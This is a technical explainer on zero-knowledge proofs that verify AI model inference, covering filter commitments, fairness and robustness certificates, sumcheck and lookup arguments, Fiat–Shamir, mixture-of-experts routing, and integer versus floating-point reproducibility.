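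With such a commitment to a filter *F*, the provider could prove both that the main model gives *y* on *x* and that *F*(*x*, *y*) is below a published threshold. Both parts of the proof must refer to the same *x* and *y*, or the provider could run the filter on a harmless text and send the customer a different one.

For blocked requests, FlashProve-Next accepts an empty reply with a public code for "blocked by an external classifier". But without a proof from the classifier, a provider can return that code for any request it would rather not answer. The main model's proof also does not cover text that a second model writes, such as the summaries of hidden reasoning that some services display.

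If a filter rewrites a reply instead of blocking it, the delivered text no longer matches the main model's output, and a full proof fails. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass have developed CommitLLM for models with public weights. It aims to detect such rewrites, as well as wrong weights and altered decoding, through later audits that avoid the heavy computation of a zero-knowledge proof.

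### Fairness and robustness

A policy can also be a requirement on the model's weights. A bank may have to show that its credit model treats two applicants alike if they differ only in sex or ethnicity, a property called individual fairness. The maker of an image classifier may want to show robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels of a given picture never change its label. Each of these claims covers many inputs, so a proof about one output can't establish it.

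Certification algorithms handle this by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose each pixel may vary by 0.01 in either direction. The algorithm carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network, layer by layer, and ends with a range for each final score. If the score for "stop sign" stays above the score for every other label across the whole range, no permitted change to the picture can alter the answer. The range may include scores that no permitted change produces, so some robust networks fail the test. A provider that runs this calculation on its private weights can prove in zero knowledge that the network passed.

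*Azkaban* (Baluta, 2026) identifies a flaw in earlier proofs of this kind. The certification algorithms usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Proof systems lose even more precision because they approximate fractions with whole numbers. As a result, a certificate can pass verification even when the network lacks the property.

For example, suppose the lead of "stop sign" over the next label could fall as low as 0.1 − 100 × 0.004 = −0.3, so the label could change. If the proof's arithmetic keeps only two decimal places, each 0.004 becomes zero, the computed minimum is 0.1, and the certificate passes. The zero-knowledge proof is still valid because the provider carried out the calculation as specified, but the specification is wrong to round so coarsely.

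Azkaban replaces this calculation with interval arithmetic that stays sound in whole numbers, including new methods for division and for sums of products. The usual way to make interval arithmetic sound is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. In the example, this rounding would make each term −0.01 and the minimum −0.9, so the certificate would correctly fail.

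Azkaban proves individual fairness up to about a hundred times faster than the best earlier system, and as far as Baluta knows, it is the first to prove robustness in zero knowledge. It works on much larger networks than its predecessors, but these are feed-forward and convolutional networks, not the transformers that language models use.

### Scoring a committed checkpoint

For transformers, Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT proves a more modest claim, about how a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) scores on particular texts. It doesn't show how the checkpoint was trained, although they present it as a proof of training. Proving how it was trained would mean covering every training step, which is impractical for language models. Kaizen, an earlier system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image network with 10 million parameters. zkLLMPoT covers only one run of the finished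 model, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long training took.

The auditor begins by choosing a measure *L* and a range of acceptable values. The trainer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the test sequences *S*. The trainer runs the model on them, reports the result *v*, and proves that

*v* = *L*(*f*(*S*, *W*))

holds for the committed weights *W*. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and *v* lies in the range. By default, *L* is the loss, which is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. A lower loss means better predictions.

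Suppose a company says it has specialised a model in biomedicine. In published experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, such training lowered the loss on unseen biomedical texts from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor might therefore accept the claim if the loss is below 1.1. The right cut-off varies by task, and the auditor has to calibrate it on other data. The auditor also needs new texts for the company's next model, since the company has seen the old ones and could train on them.

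The same procedure works for other measures. To test fairness, an auditor can compare the model's loss on texts about two groups of people. The auditor can also check for an unusually low loss on one document, which suggests that the model memorized it in training. To test safety, the auditor can measure how much probability the model gives to refusals after harmful prompts. Azkaban's fairness certificate covers all inputs within a defined range, while a score from zkLLMPoT applies only to the texts the auditor picked.

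For 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the times according to each model's dimensions. The figures are therefore estimates of proving time rather than measurements from audits of real checkpoints. A serious audit would also need many such passages, since 512 tokens is only about a page. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as "a broader guarantee about a model's safety, provenance, or fitness".

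### Why no proof covers a safety policy in general

A provider that wants to prove its model never gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent first needs a witness. Zero-knowledge methods can hide a witness but can't produce one. For an image classifier, the witness can come from the interval calculation. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a large language model and a rule like this one.

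Proving that a reply follows a policy is difficult partly because the proof needs a formula that takes the reply and returns pass or fail, and no one can write such a formula for "usable instructions for making a nerve agent". The provider can use a classifier instead, but then the proof shows only what the classifier decided, including any mistakes.

The rule also has to hold for every prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to check one by one. Interval analysis can cover endless variations of a picture because slightly different pixels are slightly different numbers. But in text, changing one word can reverse an instruction, as when "always" replaces "never". Ranges wide enough to include all prompts would almost certainly become so wide after dozens of layers that they allowed any reply.

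Testing a sample of prompts gives weaker evidence. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no violation, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.3%. A service that answers a million such prompts a day could still produce up to about 3,000 violations. Attackers also search for prompts that cause violations rather than picking them at random. Proofs of inference prevent the provider from using a better-behaved model for the test, but they don't show how the model would respond to untested prompts.

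A provider could prove the narrower claim that a committed filter approved each reply. A regulator could require this proof and have the filter tested separately for how often it misses dangerous content. If a prompt caused the model to produce harmful instructions and the filter approved them, the customer would receive them with valid proofs for both the model and the filter.

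## How the proof of a transformer's computation is built

A full proof covers every operation between the prompt's tokens and the output. Almost every large language model is a transformer, which performs nearly all of these operations in a stack of similar layers, so following one layer shows how the prover works. Each layer receives the text as a matrix with one row of numbers per token.

The layer first normalizes each row by rescaling its numbers to a standard size. It then multiplies the rows by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for each pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer uses these weights to average the values of that token and the ones before it, multiplies the average by another weight matrix, and adds the result to the token's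 original row. The second half of the layer normalizes again, then applies a weight matrix, an activation function that changes each number separately, and a last weight matrix.

The provider runs the model before building the proof, so it already knows every intermediate value. The proof only has to show that these values are consistent with each other, and checking a value is often easier than computing it. For example, checking that 7 is the square root of 49 takes one multiplication.

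### From fractions to field elements

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. The simplest kind is the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by *p*. If *p* = 101, then 12 × 9 is 7, because 108 leaves a remainder of 7. Similarly, 96 serves as −5, because 96 + 5 leaves no remainder. Division also gives whole numbers. For example, 1/23 is 22, because 23 × 22 = 506, which leaves a remainder of 1.

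A model's weights and activations are fractions, so the provider first converts the model to use integers. Qu and colleagues represent a fraction *x* by a whole number *q* with the formula *x* = *S*(*q* − *z*), where *S* is a scale and *z* is an offset. All the numbers in a layer or matrix usually share the same *S* and *z*. With *S* = 0.1 and *z* = 0, an activation of 1.2 becomes 12 and a weight of −0.5 becomes −5. Their product is −60, in units of 0.01. To return to units of 0.1, the model divides by 10 and gets −6.

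Most such divisions leave a fraction, which the model has to round. Without the division, the numbers would grow from layer to layer until they passed *p* and wrapped around, as 108 did above. The field also has to be large enough for the sums inside a single matrix product. A sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers stays below about 67 million in absolute value, so a 31-bit prime is large enough.

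### Committing to the intermediate values

The provider next commits to the intermediate values, including the rounded result of each step. In zkGPT, one commitment to the weights serves all users, but the intermediate values depend on the prompt, so every request needs a new commitment to them. The provider must make this commitment before seeing any of the verifier's random challenges, because otherwise it could adjust the values to suit the challenges.

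The commitment treats a list of values as a polynomial. For the list 6, 8, this is the line 6 + 2*X*, which equals 6 at *X* = 0 and 8 at *X* = 1. The line also has a value at every other point in the field, such as 12 at *X* = 3. A list of four values needs two variables, a list of eight needs three, and so on. Cryptographers call this polynomial the multilinear extension of the list. It matches the list wherever every variable is 0 or 1, and no variable has a power higher than one.

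Changing a single value in the list changes the extension at almost every point of a large field, so a verifier who checks one random point will almost certainly detect one wrong value among billions.

### Proving a matrix product with sumcheck

Suppose the layer multiplies an input *A* by a weight matrix *B*:

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], *AB* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The provider claims that the top right entry of the product is 22. This entry is the top row of *A* times the right column of *B*, or 1 × 6 + 2 × 8. The row's extension is 1 + *X* and the column's is 6 + 2*X*. Multiplying the two gives

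*g*(*X*) = (1 + *X*)(6 + 2*X*) = 6 + 8*X* + 2*X*²

and the claim becomes *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 22. The sumcheck protocol checks a claim of this form in four steps:

1. The provider sends the coefficients 6, 8 and 2.
2. The verifier computes *g*(0) = 6 and *g*(1) = 16, which add up to 22 as claimed.
3. The verifier draws a random number, here 3, and computes *g*(3) = 6 + 24 + 18 = 48.
4. The verifier checks 48 against the matrices. At *X* = 3 the row's extension is 4 and the column's is 12, and 4 × 12 = 48.

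Without the last step, the verifier would accept any polynomial with the right sum. The verifier saves no work on matrices this small. When each entry is a sum of 4,096 terms, the protocol takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms and 2¹² = 4,096. The verifier still needs only one value from the extension of each matrix at the end.

Suppose the provider claims 23 instead. The true polynomial fails step 2, because its two values add up to 22. The provider has to send a different polynomial, such as *h*(*X*) = 6 + 9*X* + 2*X*², which passes because 6 + 17 = 23. But at *X* = 3 it gives 51, while the matrices still give 48, so the verifier rejects.

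A cleverer provider would choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at the point the verifier will check. Modulo 101, the polynomial 33 + 34*X* + 24*X*² has the right sum, since its values at 0 and 1 are 33 and 91, which add up to 124 and leave a remainder of 23. At *X* = 3 it gives 351, which leaves 48, the same as the true polynomial. The two also agree at *X* = 5 but nowhere else, because two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two points. If the provider has to send the polynomial before it knows the challenge, the cheat works with probability 2/101. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the probability is 2⁻¹²⁷. Over *r* rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most 2*r* divided by the size of the field.

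Real protocols also pick the entry at random, because a provider could get the top right entry right and falsify another one. The verifier chooses a point in the extension of the whole product, which mixes all the entries. In the example, the point with row coordinate 2 and column coordinate 3 gives

19 × 2 + 22 × (−3) + 43 × (−4) + 50 × 6 = 100

At the same coordinates, the rows of *A* combine to (5, 6) and the columns of *B* to (8, 10), and 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. Sumcheck can then prove this sum as before. If the provider had changed the 43 to 44, the first calculation would have given 96 instead of 100. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the random point adds at most 24 divided by the field size to the chance of accepting a wrong product, and the 12 rounds of sumcheck add at most the same amount. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the total is below 2⁻¹²².

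Sumcheck adds little arithmetic to a large matrix product. Multiplying 1,024 tokens by the 768 × 3,072 feed-forward matrix of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, takes 2.4 billion multiplications. The protocol that Qu and colleagues use for matrix products takes work proportional to the number of entries in the two matrices, which have about 3.1 million entries in this example.

### Lookup arguments

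A finite field has addition and multiplication but no natural order. In the field with 101 elements, −2 and 99 are the same element, so "greater than zero" has no meaning until the prover and verifier agree on which range of integers the elements represent. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest, therefore has no short formula in field arithmetic. A prover can compute it by splitting each number into bits, but this adds many steps per number.

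Most recent systems instead use a lookup argument, which proves that every claimed pair of input and output occurs in a public table. Suppose a layer applies ReLU to the inputs −1, 2, 2 and 0 and gets 0, 2, 2 and 0. The verifier draws a random number, here 10, to compress each pair (*x*, *y*) into the value *x* + 10*y*.

| Input *x* | Output *y* | *x* + 10*y* | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
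| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 2 |

The provider commits to the pairs and to the counts in the last column. It then shows that two sums of fractions are equal at a random point λ. One sum has a fraction for each pair, and the other has a fraction for each row of the table, multiplied by its count:

1/(λ + 1) + 1/(λ − 22) + 1/(λ − 22) + 1/λ = 1/(λ + 1) + 1/λ + 2/(λ − 22)

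If the provider claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, that pair would compress to 9 and add 1/(λ − 9) to the left side. No choice of counts produces this fraction on the right, so the two sides would differ for almost every λ. This method is called LogUp. In DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues use a version of it that proves the sums with sumchecks.

A table that lists only the numbers from 0 to some maximum gives a range check, which is how proofs handle rounding. Suppose the model rounds 17/5 = 3.4 to 3. Qu and colleagues let the provider supply the 3 as "advice", and the proof checks that

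5 × (2 × 3 − 1) ≤ 2 × 17 < 5 × (2 × 3 + 1)

or 25 ≤ 34 < 35. The inequality holds when 34 − 25 = 9 and 34 − 34 = 0 both appear in the range table. If the provider had supplied 4, the first difference would be 34 − 35 = −1, which in the field is *p* − 1 and far outside the table. Earlier systems imitated division step by step and needed hundreds or thousands of relations for each one.

Some of these tables would need more than 2³² rows. zkGPT handles them with Lasso, a lookup protocol that splits a large table into small ones, much as one can check an eight-digit number by checking each half. With two tables of 65,536 rows each, a million range checks require the provider to commit to about 6 million field elements instead of working through 4.3 billion rows.

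### Softmax and normalization

Softmax combines several of these checks. Suppose a token's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The model subtracts the largest score, which leaves 0, −1 and −2, and looks up the exponentials in a table. In units of 0.01 they are 100, 37 and 14, which add up to 151. Dividing each by the sum and rounding gives weights of 66%, 25% and 9%.

The provider has to prove that 2 is the largest score, using a range check for every other score. It also has to prove one table lookup for each exponential and one rounding for each division. Softmax without intermediate rounding gives the second token 24.47%, which rounds to 24%, while the integer model gives 25%. The proof is still valid because it certifies the integer model's arithmetic.

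Attention needs many of these checks because every token has a score for itself and each token before it. At 1,024 tokens, one attention head (one of several parallel copies of the calculation) has 524,800 scores. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, which makes about 76 million scores in total.

Qu and colleagues reduce the number of checks by rounding less often. In the example, the model can multiply the values by 100, 37 and 14, add them up, and divide once by 151, without first rounding the three weights. Together with a similar change to the score calculation, this cuts the rounding checks in one layer of GPT-2's attention from 19.7 million to 7.1 million at 1,024 tokens, by their formulas. At 32 tokens the saving is only about 30%, because most of the roundings are then elsewhere. The result is never less accurate than it would be with two roundings.

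For normalization, many recent models divide each row by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) gives a whole-number version. The squares of the row 3, 4, 0, 5 add up to 50. Dividing by 4 gives 12 with a remainder of 2, and the proof checks both numbers through 50 = 12 × 4 + 2. The method then adds 1 to the 12, giving 13, to avoid ever dividing by zero. The provider supplies the square root rounded down, 3, and the proof checks that 3² ≤ 13 < 4². zkGPT rounds square roots to the nearest whole number, so it would give 4 for the same 13. A proof under either rule is valid only for an integer model that uses that rule.

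These nonlinear steps are a small part of the arithmetic in ordinary inference. GPT-2's feed-forward matrix takes 768 multiplications to produce each number, and the model then applies the activation function to that number once. In the proof, sumcheck processes only the 3.1 million entries of the two matrices being multiplied, but the 1,024 tokens produce another 3.1 million numbers that go through the activation function, and each needs its own check. That is about one check per matrix entry, and a check takes more work than processing an entry because the provider has to commit to extra values for it. Qu and colleagues found that range checks were the bottleneck in their system.

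*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that nonlinear operations take 100 to 200 times as much computation to prove as linear ones. It argues that this overhead is fundamental for interactive oracle proofs, a large family of proof systems in which the verifier reads only a few positions of each long message from the prover. It gives the same range for neural inference as a whole. However, FlashProve belongs to this family and has a reported overhead of about 72 times, so 100 times is not the minimum for inference.

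### Linking each output to the next input

Proving each step separately does not show that the final output came from the customer's prompt. A provider could prove that it computed the first layer correctly on the prompt and the second layer correctly on an unrelated matrix, and both proofs would pass.

Sumcheck is one way to join the steps. The example ended with a claim about the input matrix, that its top row's extension is 4 at *X* = 3. This input is the previous step's output, so the proof of that step can start from the same claim and reduce it to a claim about its own input. The GKR protocol (named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum) works backwards through a whole computation like this. In zkGPT, the chain can stop at each rounding, because the rounded values are already in the commitment, and start again from the unrounded ones.

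Wang uses a fingerprint to check that both steps use the same matrix. Each step multiplies the matrix's entries by 1, *z*, *z*² and so on, with the same random *z*, and adds the results. The proof checks that the two sums agree. For the product above and *z* = 10, the fingerprint is 19 + 220 + 4,300 + 50,000 = 54,539. A provider that knew *z* in advance could change 19 to 29 and 22 to 21 without changing the fingerprint, so it has to fix the values before anyone draws *z*. Wang also proposes proving the weight side of a matrix product once and reusing it, which is safe only if the provider can't learn *z* before it fixes the values for the next request.

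FlashProve-Next stores each intermediate matrix once, in the hash tree that commits to the trace. The step that writes a matrix and every step that reads it use the same location in the tree, which the proof derives from the model's committed structure. Song also requires any change of number format to happen inside the step that produces the matrix, so nothing can alter the matrix between steps.

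Finally, the proof has to connect the logits to the reply. If the model takes the most likely token, the provider uses a range check for each token in the vocabulary to prove that the chosen token's logit is at least as high as every other.

### Opening the weight commitment

Every sumcheck on a weight matrix leaves a claim such as "the right column of *B* has the value 12 at *X* = 3". The verifier doesn't have *B*, so the provider has to prove the claim against the weight commitment.

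To do so, the provider combines the rows of *B* into a single row. At *X* = 3, the first row is multiplied by −2 and the second by 3, which gives −2 × (5, 6) + 3 × (7, 8) = (11, 12). The right-hand entry matches the claimed value of 12. The provider must still show that (11, 12) is this combination of the committed rows.

With a hash-based commitment, the error-correcting code makes this possible. If each row's entries become the coefficients of a line, the two rows of *B* encode to 5 + 6*t* and 7 + 8*t*, which equal 17 and 23 at *t* = 2. Combining those values gives −2 × 17 + 3 × 23 = 35. The combined row encodes to 11 + 12*t*, which also equals 35 at *t* = 2. Checks at enough random positions would expose a false combined row.

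Liang and colleagues use Pedersen commitments, so the verifier can combine the published commitments to the rows into a commitment to the combined row, and no spot checks are needed. The provider then proves the claimed value against that commitment without sending the combined row.

A proof for a large model produces many such claims. According to 杨, FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for one inference. Provers multiply the claims by powers of another random number and add them up, so that one opening can settle many claims.

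The messages in the example are not yet zero knowledge. A customer who knows that the input row is (1, 2) can divide 6 + 8*X* + 2*X*² by 1 + *X* and get 6 + 2*X*, which reveals the weights 6 and 8. To prevent this, the provider commits in advance to a random polynomial, say 5 + 4*X* + 7*X*², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 21. The verifier draws a random multiplier, say 2, and the provider runs the sumcheck on the true polynomial plus twice the random one. The provider sends 16 + 16*X* + 16*X*², and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 22 + 2 × 21 = 64. In the finite field used in a real proof, the random part hides everything about the true polynomial except what the check requires.

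The final 12 would also leak something about the weights, so the prover must mask it separately or keep it inside a commitment. According to Liang and colleagues, masking the sumcheck messages requires one extra committed polynomial per argument. Qu and colleagues describe masking only as a possible addition to zkGPT's protocol.

### Removing the interaction

So far the verifier has drawn each challenge itself after receiving the provider's message. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes this exchange by having the provider compute the challenges with a hash function. The provider first hashes the public statement, which includes the weight commitment, the prompt and the reply, together with its commitment to the intermediate values. It uses the result as the first challenge. After each further message, it hashes everything so far to get the next challenge. The verifier later recomputes the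 hashes to check every challenge in the proof.

In the sumcheck example, the challenge 3 would come from hashing data that includes the coefficients 6, 8 and 2. If a cheating provider replaces them with 33, 34 and 24, which would pass if the challenge were 3 or 5, the hash changes and the challenge most likely does too. The provider can keep trying other false polynomials, since no verifier is there to notice the failures. It would need about 50 attempts to succeed in a field of 101 elements, and about 2¹²⁷ in a field of 2¹²⁸.

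A designer therefore has to account for the number of attempts as well as the error in each. If each of 2,000 sumchecks had the error of 2⁻¹²² calculated above, a provider with 2⁶⁴ attempts would get a false proof accepted with a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴⁷. Other parts of a proof can have larger errors, such as the spot check on the weight commitment in FlashProve-Next, which misses a false combined row with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁶ per attempt. These figures hold only if the hash covers the whole statement, because a provider may be able to choose any omitted part afterwards.

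Razzaq reports that FlashProve also uses hash functions to compile an interactive oracle proof into a single message. The provider hashes its long messages into trees and reveals only the entries at the positions that the challenges select.

The transformation also makes it harder to spread proving over many processors. Each challenge depends on all the messages before it, so the prover cannot begin a round until it has finished the previous one.

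### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of feed-forward blocks called experts. A small weight matrix called the router scores the experts for each token, and the token goes only to those with the highest scores. In such a layer, Llama 4 Maverick sends each token to one of 128 experts and to a block that all tokens share, so each token uses only a small fraction of the model's parameters.

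The proof must first show that the router chose the right expert. It covers the router's matrix product, then uses range checks to show that no other expert scored higher. These checks involve all 128 scores but none of the other experts' weights. The provider then proves only the chosen expert's matrix products.

The verifier must not learn which expert was selected. Song treats the routing as secret, along with whether the model has experts at all. An ordinary opening of the commitment would reveal the selection, because it shows which part of the weights the proof refers to.

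FlashProve-Next hides which experts the router chose by using a secret list of multipliers. Suppose there are four experts with the weights (5, 6), (7, 8), (2, 9) and (4, 1), and the tokens used the second and the fourth. At the public point *X* = 3, the extensions of these two equal 10 and −5. With a random multiplier of 10, the combined claim is 10 + 10 × (−5) = −40. The provider commits to the list (0, 1, 0, 10) and to the combined weights, (7, 8) + 10 × (4, 1) = (47, 18), whose extension at 3 is also −40. A lookup argument shows that the nonzero multipliers are at the positions the router chose, and a spot check like the one above shows that (47, 18) combines the committed weights correctly. Both checks run on hidden values, so the verifier learns only that they succeeded.

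Experts with a multiplier of zero contribute nothing, so the prover can skip their weights when it computes the combination. Every proof has the same number of slots for such claims, because a varying number would reveal something about the routing. Song has run the mixture-of-experts part on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, but with public weights, so the run did not test the hiding.

FlashProve's speed depends on the same saving. Razzaq reports that the prover's work grows with the 17 billion active parameters, and 杨 puts the avoided computation at more than 95%. These figures are per token, and different tokens go to different experts. If the router spread 1,024 tokens evenly over 128 experts, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one expert in a layer went unused. A long request therefore probably uses nearly all the weights. FlashProve streams the weights through the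 GPU in layer-sized segments, as Pogorelec notes, so a single pass can serve all the tokens in a batch.

### The designs of zkGPT, DeepProve and OpenLLM

zkGPT is built around GPT-2 and gets much of its efficiency from treating the model as a whole. Qu and colleagues combine GKR for additions and multiplications, a dedicated sumcheck for matrix products, and Lasso for rounding and exponentials. They replace GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, with an approximation that is easier to prove. Because the integer model's numbers are small, the prover can replace many field multiplications with additions. For the 3,072 × 768 matrix, it needs about 4.5 million additions where the usual method takes 8.4 million multiplications and 4.2 million additions. A technique they call circuit squeeze places the checks of different layers side by side, which is possible because the commitment already contains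 the rounded values that connect them. This gives many processors something to do between challenges. The public input is the prompt after the model has turned its tokens into rows of numbers, so someone has to check that conversion separately.

DeepProve covers a whole reply, while Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. Because DeepProve certifies only the finished sequence, it avoids both a circuit that grows with the square of the reply's length and a computationally demanding model of computer memory. Like zkGPT, it relies on sumcheck and lookups, but it supports two model families. For GPT-2 it covers standard attention and layer normalization. For Google's Gemma 3 it adds root-mean-square normalization, rotary embeddings (which encode each token's position) and a form of attention in which several heads share keys and values. Its code covers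 everything from token embeddings to the choice of the most likely next token. The prover can also divide the work among several machines, so each needs less memory.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) breaks inference into reusable operators, gives each its own proof method, and combines these into a proof for the whole model. A developer supporting a new architecture can then reuse the existing operators and write only the missing ones. The methods for nonlinear functions are non-interactive by design, and Yang and colleagues report smaller proofs and better numerical accuracy than earlier systems. Fixed boundaries between operators probably rule out some of the savings in zkGPT, which come from merging a rounding in one operation with a rounding in the next. But those mergers have to be worked out again for every new kind of layer.

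## Making the proven computation match the served one

Most of these proofs describe an integer model, but providers usually serve their models in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Because of this rounding, two correct runs of the same weights on the same prompt can give slightly different logits and occasionally different replies.

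Suppose the hardware keeps three decimal digits, and the logit for "yes" is the sum 10 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04. Adding from left to right first gives 10.04, which rounds to 10.0. Each further 0.04 disappears in the same way, so the logit is 10.0. Adding from right to left combines the small numbers into 0.16 first, and 10.16 rounds to 10.2. If the logit for "no" is 10.1, a model that always takes the most likely token answers "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second. Every later token then continues a different text. (Real formats can be coarser than this. The common bfloat16 keeps eight binary digits, which is fewer than three decimal ones.)

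GPU software divides a long sum among many processors in a way that depends on the chip, the software version and the batch (the requests that the server processes together). *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes two common inference programs, vLLM and HF transformers, as deterministic but not invariant. Repeating a run exactly gives the same bits, but changing the batch can change them. The customer does not see or control the batch.

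A proof could reproduce each of these roundings, but it would lose most of the benefit of sumcheck, which handles a sum of 4,096 products efficiently only if no intermediate result is rounded. Whole numbers avoid the problem because their addition is exact. In units of 0.01, the sum above is 1,016 whatever order the terms are added in, and the model can round it once at the end.

A provider can serve the integer model, or keep serving the floating-point model and prove the computation of a close integer copy. Song's FlashProve-Next offers a third option: proving that the floating-point run stayed within known rounding errors.

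### Serving the integer model

Sable works only for a provider that serves the integer model. Solberg stores the weights and the inputs to each matrix product as whole numbers from −127 to 127, and applies the scale only after summing. To keep the lookup tables the same on every machine, Solberg recomputes to 60 digits any entry close to a rounding boundary. The reply then doesn't depend on the batch or the GPU, and the proof covers it bit for bit.

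Rounding this coarsely reduces accuracy somewhat. On WikiText-2, a test set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. If the mismatches were independent, the two models would write the same 20-token reply about 5% of the time.

An integer model's replies can differ from the original's without being worse. On two newer Qwen3 models, Solberg's integer versions score within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Some of the loss is avoidable. Solberg traces about a third of the perplexity gap in Qwen2.5-32B to the 8-bit queries and keys. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, dividing the precision between queries and keys separately for each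 group of attention heads removed 53% of the gap without adding work to the proof.

Sable's statement does not involve the original checkpoint, so an evaluator who tested the 16-bit model would have to repeat the tests on the integer version.

An honest provider can still fail to produce a proof. Sable's integer model is undefined on inputs that push an intermediate value out of its permitted range, and the prover stops when this happens. A customer can confirm the failure by running the integer model if the weights are public, but would otherwise have to trust the provider's account.

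### Proving an integer copy

FlashProve also proves an integer model, which its builders derived from a 4-bit release of Maverick's weights. According to Solberg, the integer model's most likely token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4% in another. These figures combine the effects of 4-bit weights and integer arithmetic. FlashProve's builders ran no task benchmarks, so it is unclear how much the differences matter to a user.

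Suppose a provider serves the 16-bit Maverick and uses FlashProve to prove the replies. In a 200-token reply, the integer copy would rank a different token first at about 14 to 19 positions, so a check that accepts only the copy's top-ranked token would reject almost every honest reply of that length. FlashProve's optional policy for stored replies uses a looser criterion, which lets more honest replies pass but also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to substitute a smaller model. A smaller model often outputs a token that the larger one ranks first or close to first, and a loose check would accept all of those tokens.

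A more accurate copy of the served model would produce fewer mismatches. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) replaces softmax, activation functions and normalization with tables of 65,536 entries. Across six combinations of model and text, the tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001. The errors grew slowly with depth, from 0.00005 after one layer to 0.00014 after twelve. The largest model tested had 1.1 billion parameters. These tests measured only the error from the tables, but Sable's loss also comes from rounding the inputs to matrix products. Wang lists perplexity changes of up to about 0.5% for the earlier systems zkLLM and zkGPT, and Gailly and colleagues report no "significant loss in accuracy" for DeepProve.

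Perplexity is an average, so it can barely change even when some individual outputs differ. In the "yes" and "no" example, an error of 0.1 in one logit was enough to change the answer. A copy with errors a thousand times smaller would still give a different answer whenever two logits were close enough. An honest provider who proves a copy can therefore make failures rare but can't rule them out.

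### Proving a random choice

FlashProve's default check covers only greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, while most chat services draw tokens at random. Song describes FlashProve's decoding as "greedy or fixed-seed", which still leaves out ordinary sampling with fresh randomness.

Proving only the logits does little to show that a token was sampled at random. If a token has a 2% probability, a provider that picked it on purpose can claim to have drawn it by chance. The proof has to fix both the random number and the rule that turns it into a token, and the provider must not be able to choose the number after seeing which token it would produce.

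Sable gets its random numbers from the seed that the customer's nonce determines. For each new token, it hashes the seed with the token's position to get a fraction between 0 and 1. The rule for choosing a token with this fraction is simple enough to check inside the proof. Suppose three candidate tokens have the whole-number weights 60, 30 and 10, and the fraction is 0.72. Multiplying the fraction by the total weight of 100 gives 72. The first token covers 0 to 59, the second 60 to 89 and the third 90 to 99, so the model must output the second. The proof uses range checks to show that 60 ≤ 72 < 90.

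In real use the weights come from a table of exponentials and the temperature. Any token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one gets a weight of zero, so Sable can never choose it. This changes the model's behaviour slightly, but it is part of the published rule.

Sampling also creates near ties. If rounding had changed the weights to 73, 17 and 10, the total would still be 100, but the same random number, 72, would have selected the first token. Much smaller changes can alter which token is selected when the random number falls next to a boundary. An integer model always puts the boundary in the same place, while a floating-point model may move it slightly with each batch.

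### What a failed proof can reveal

Song's main objection to proving an integer copy is that an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove its reply. The copy diverges from the served model on long texts and disagrees with it when candidate tokens are nearly tied in sampling, and in those cases the copy doesn't support the reply that the customer received.

A failed proof also leaks information, because whether two logits nearly tied depends on the weights, the hidden system prompt and any hidden reasoning. An attacker could ask the model to choose between two words and vary the question until the proofs began to fail. The attacker would then know that two hidden logits were almost equal. Since the batch affects rounding, a failure could even depend on another customer's request.

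This breaks the definition of zero knowledge. The simulator in that definition has no access to the hidden values, so it can't determine which requests should fail. Suppose one response in 2²⁰, or about a million, fails for numerical reasons. An attacker who sends 2²⁰ requests then has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, while a simulated service would show none. But telling the real service from the simulated one is much easier than recovering a weight or a hidden prompt. Song's argument rules out strict zero knowledge for such a service, but it doesn't establish how much an attacker could learn in practice.

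A provider can't solve this by reporting each failed proof as an outage, because a report triggered by a hidden near tie reveals the near tie. Song therefore accepts outages only when the decision to declare them depends on public facts, such as scheduled maintenance or a bug found in offline tests.

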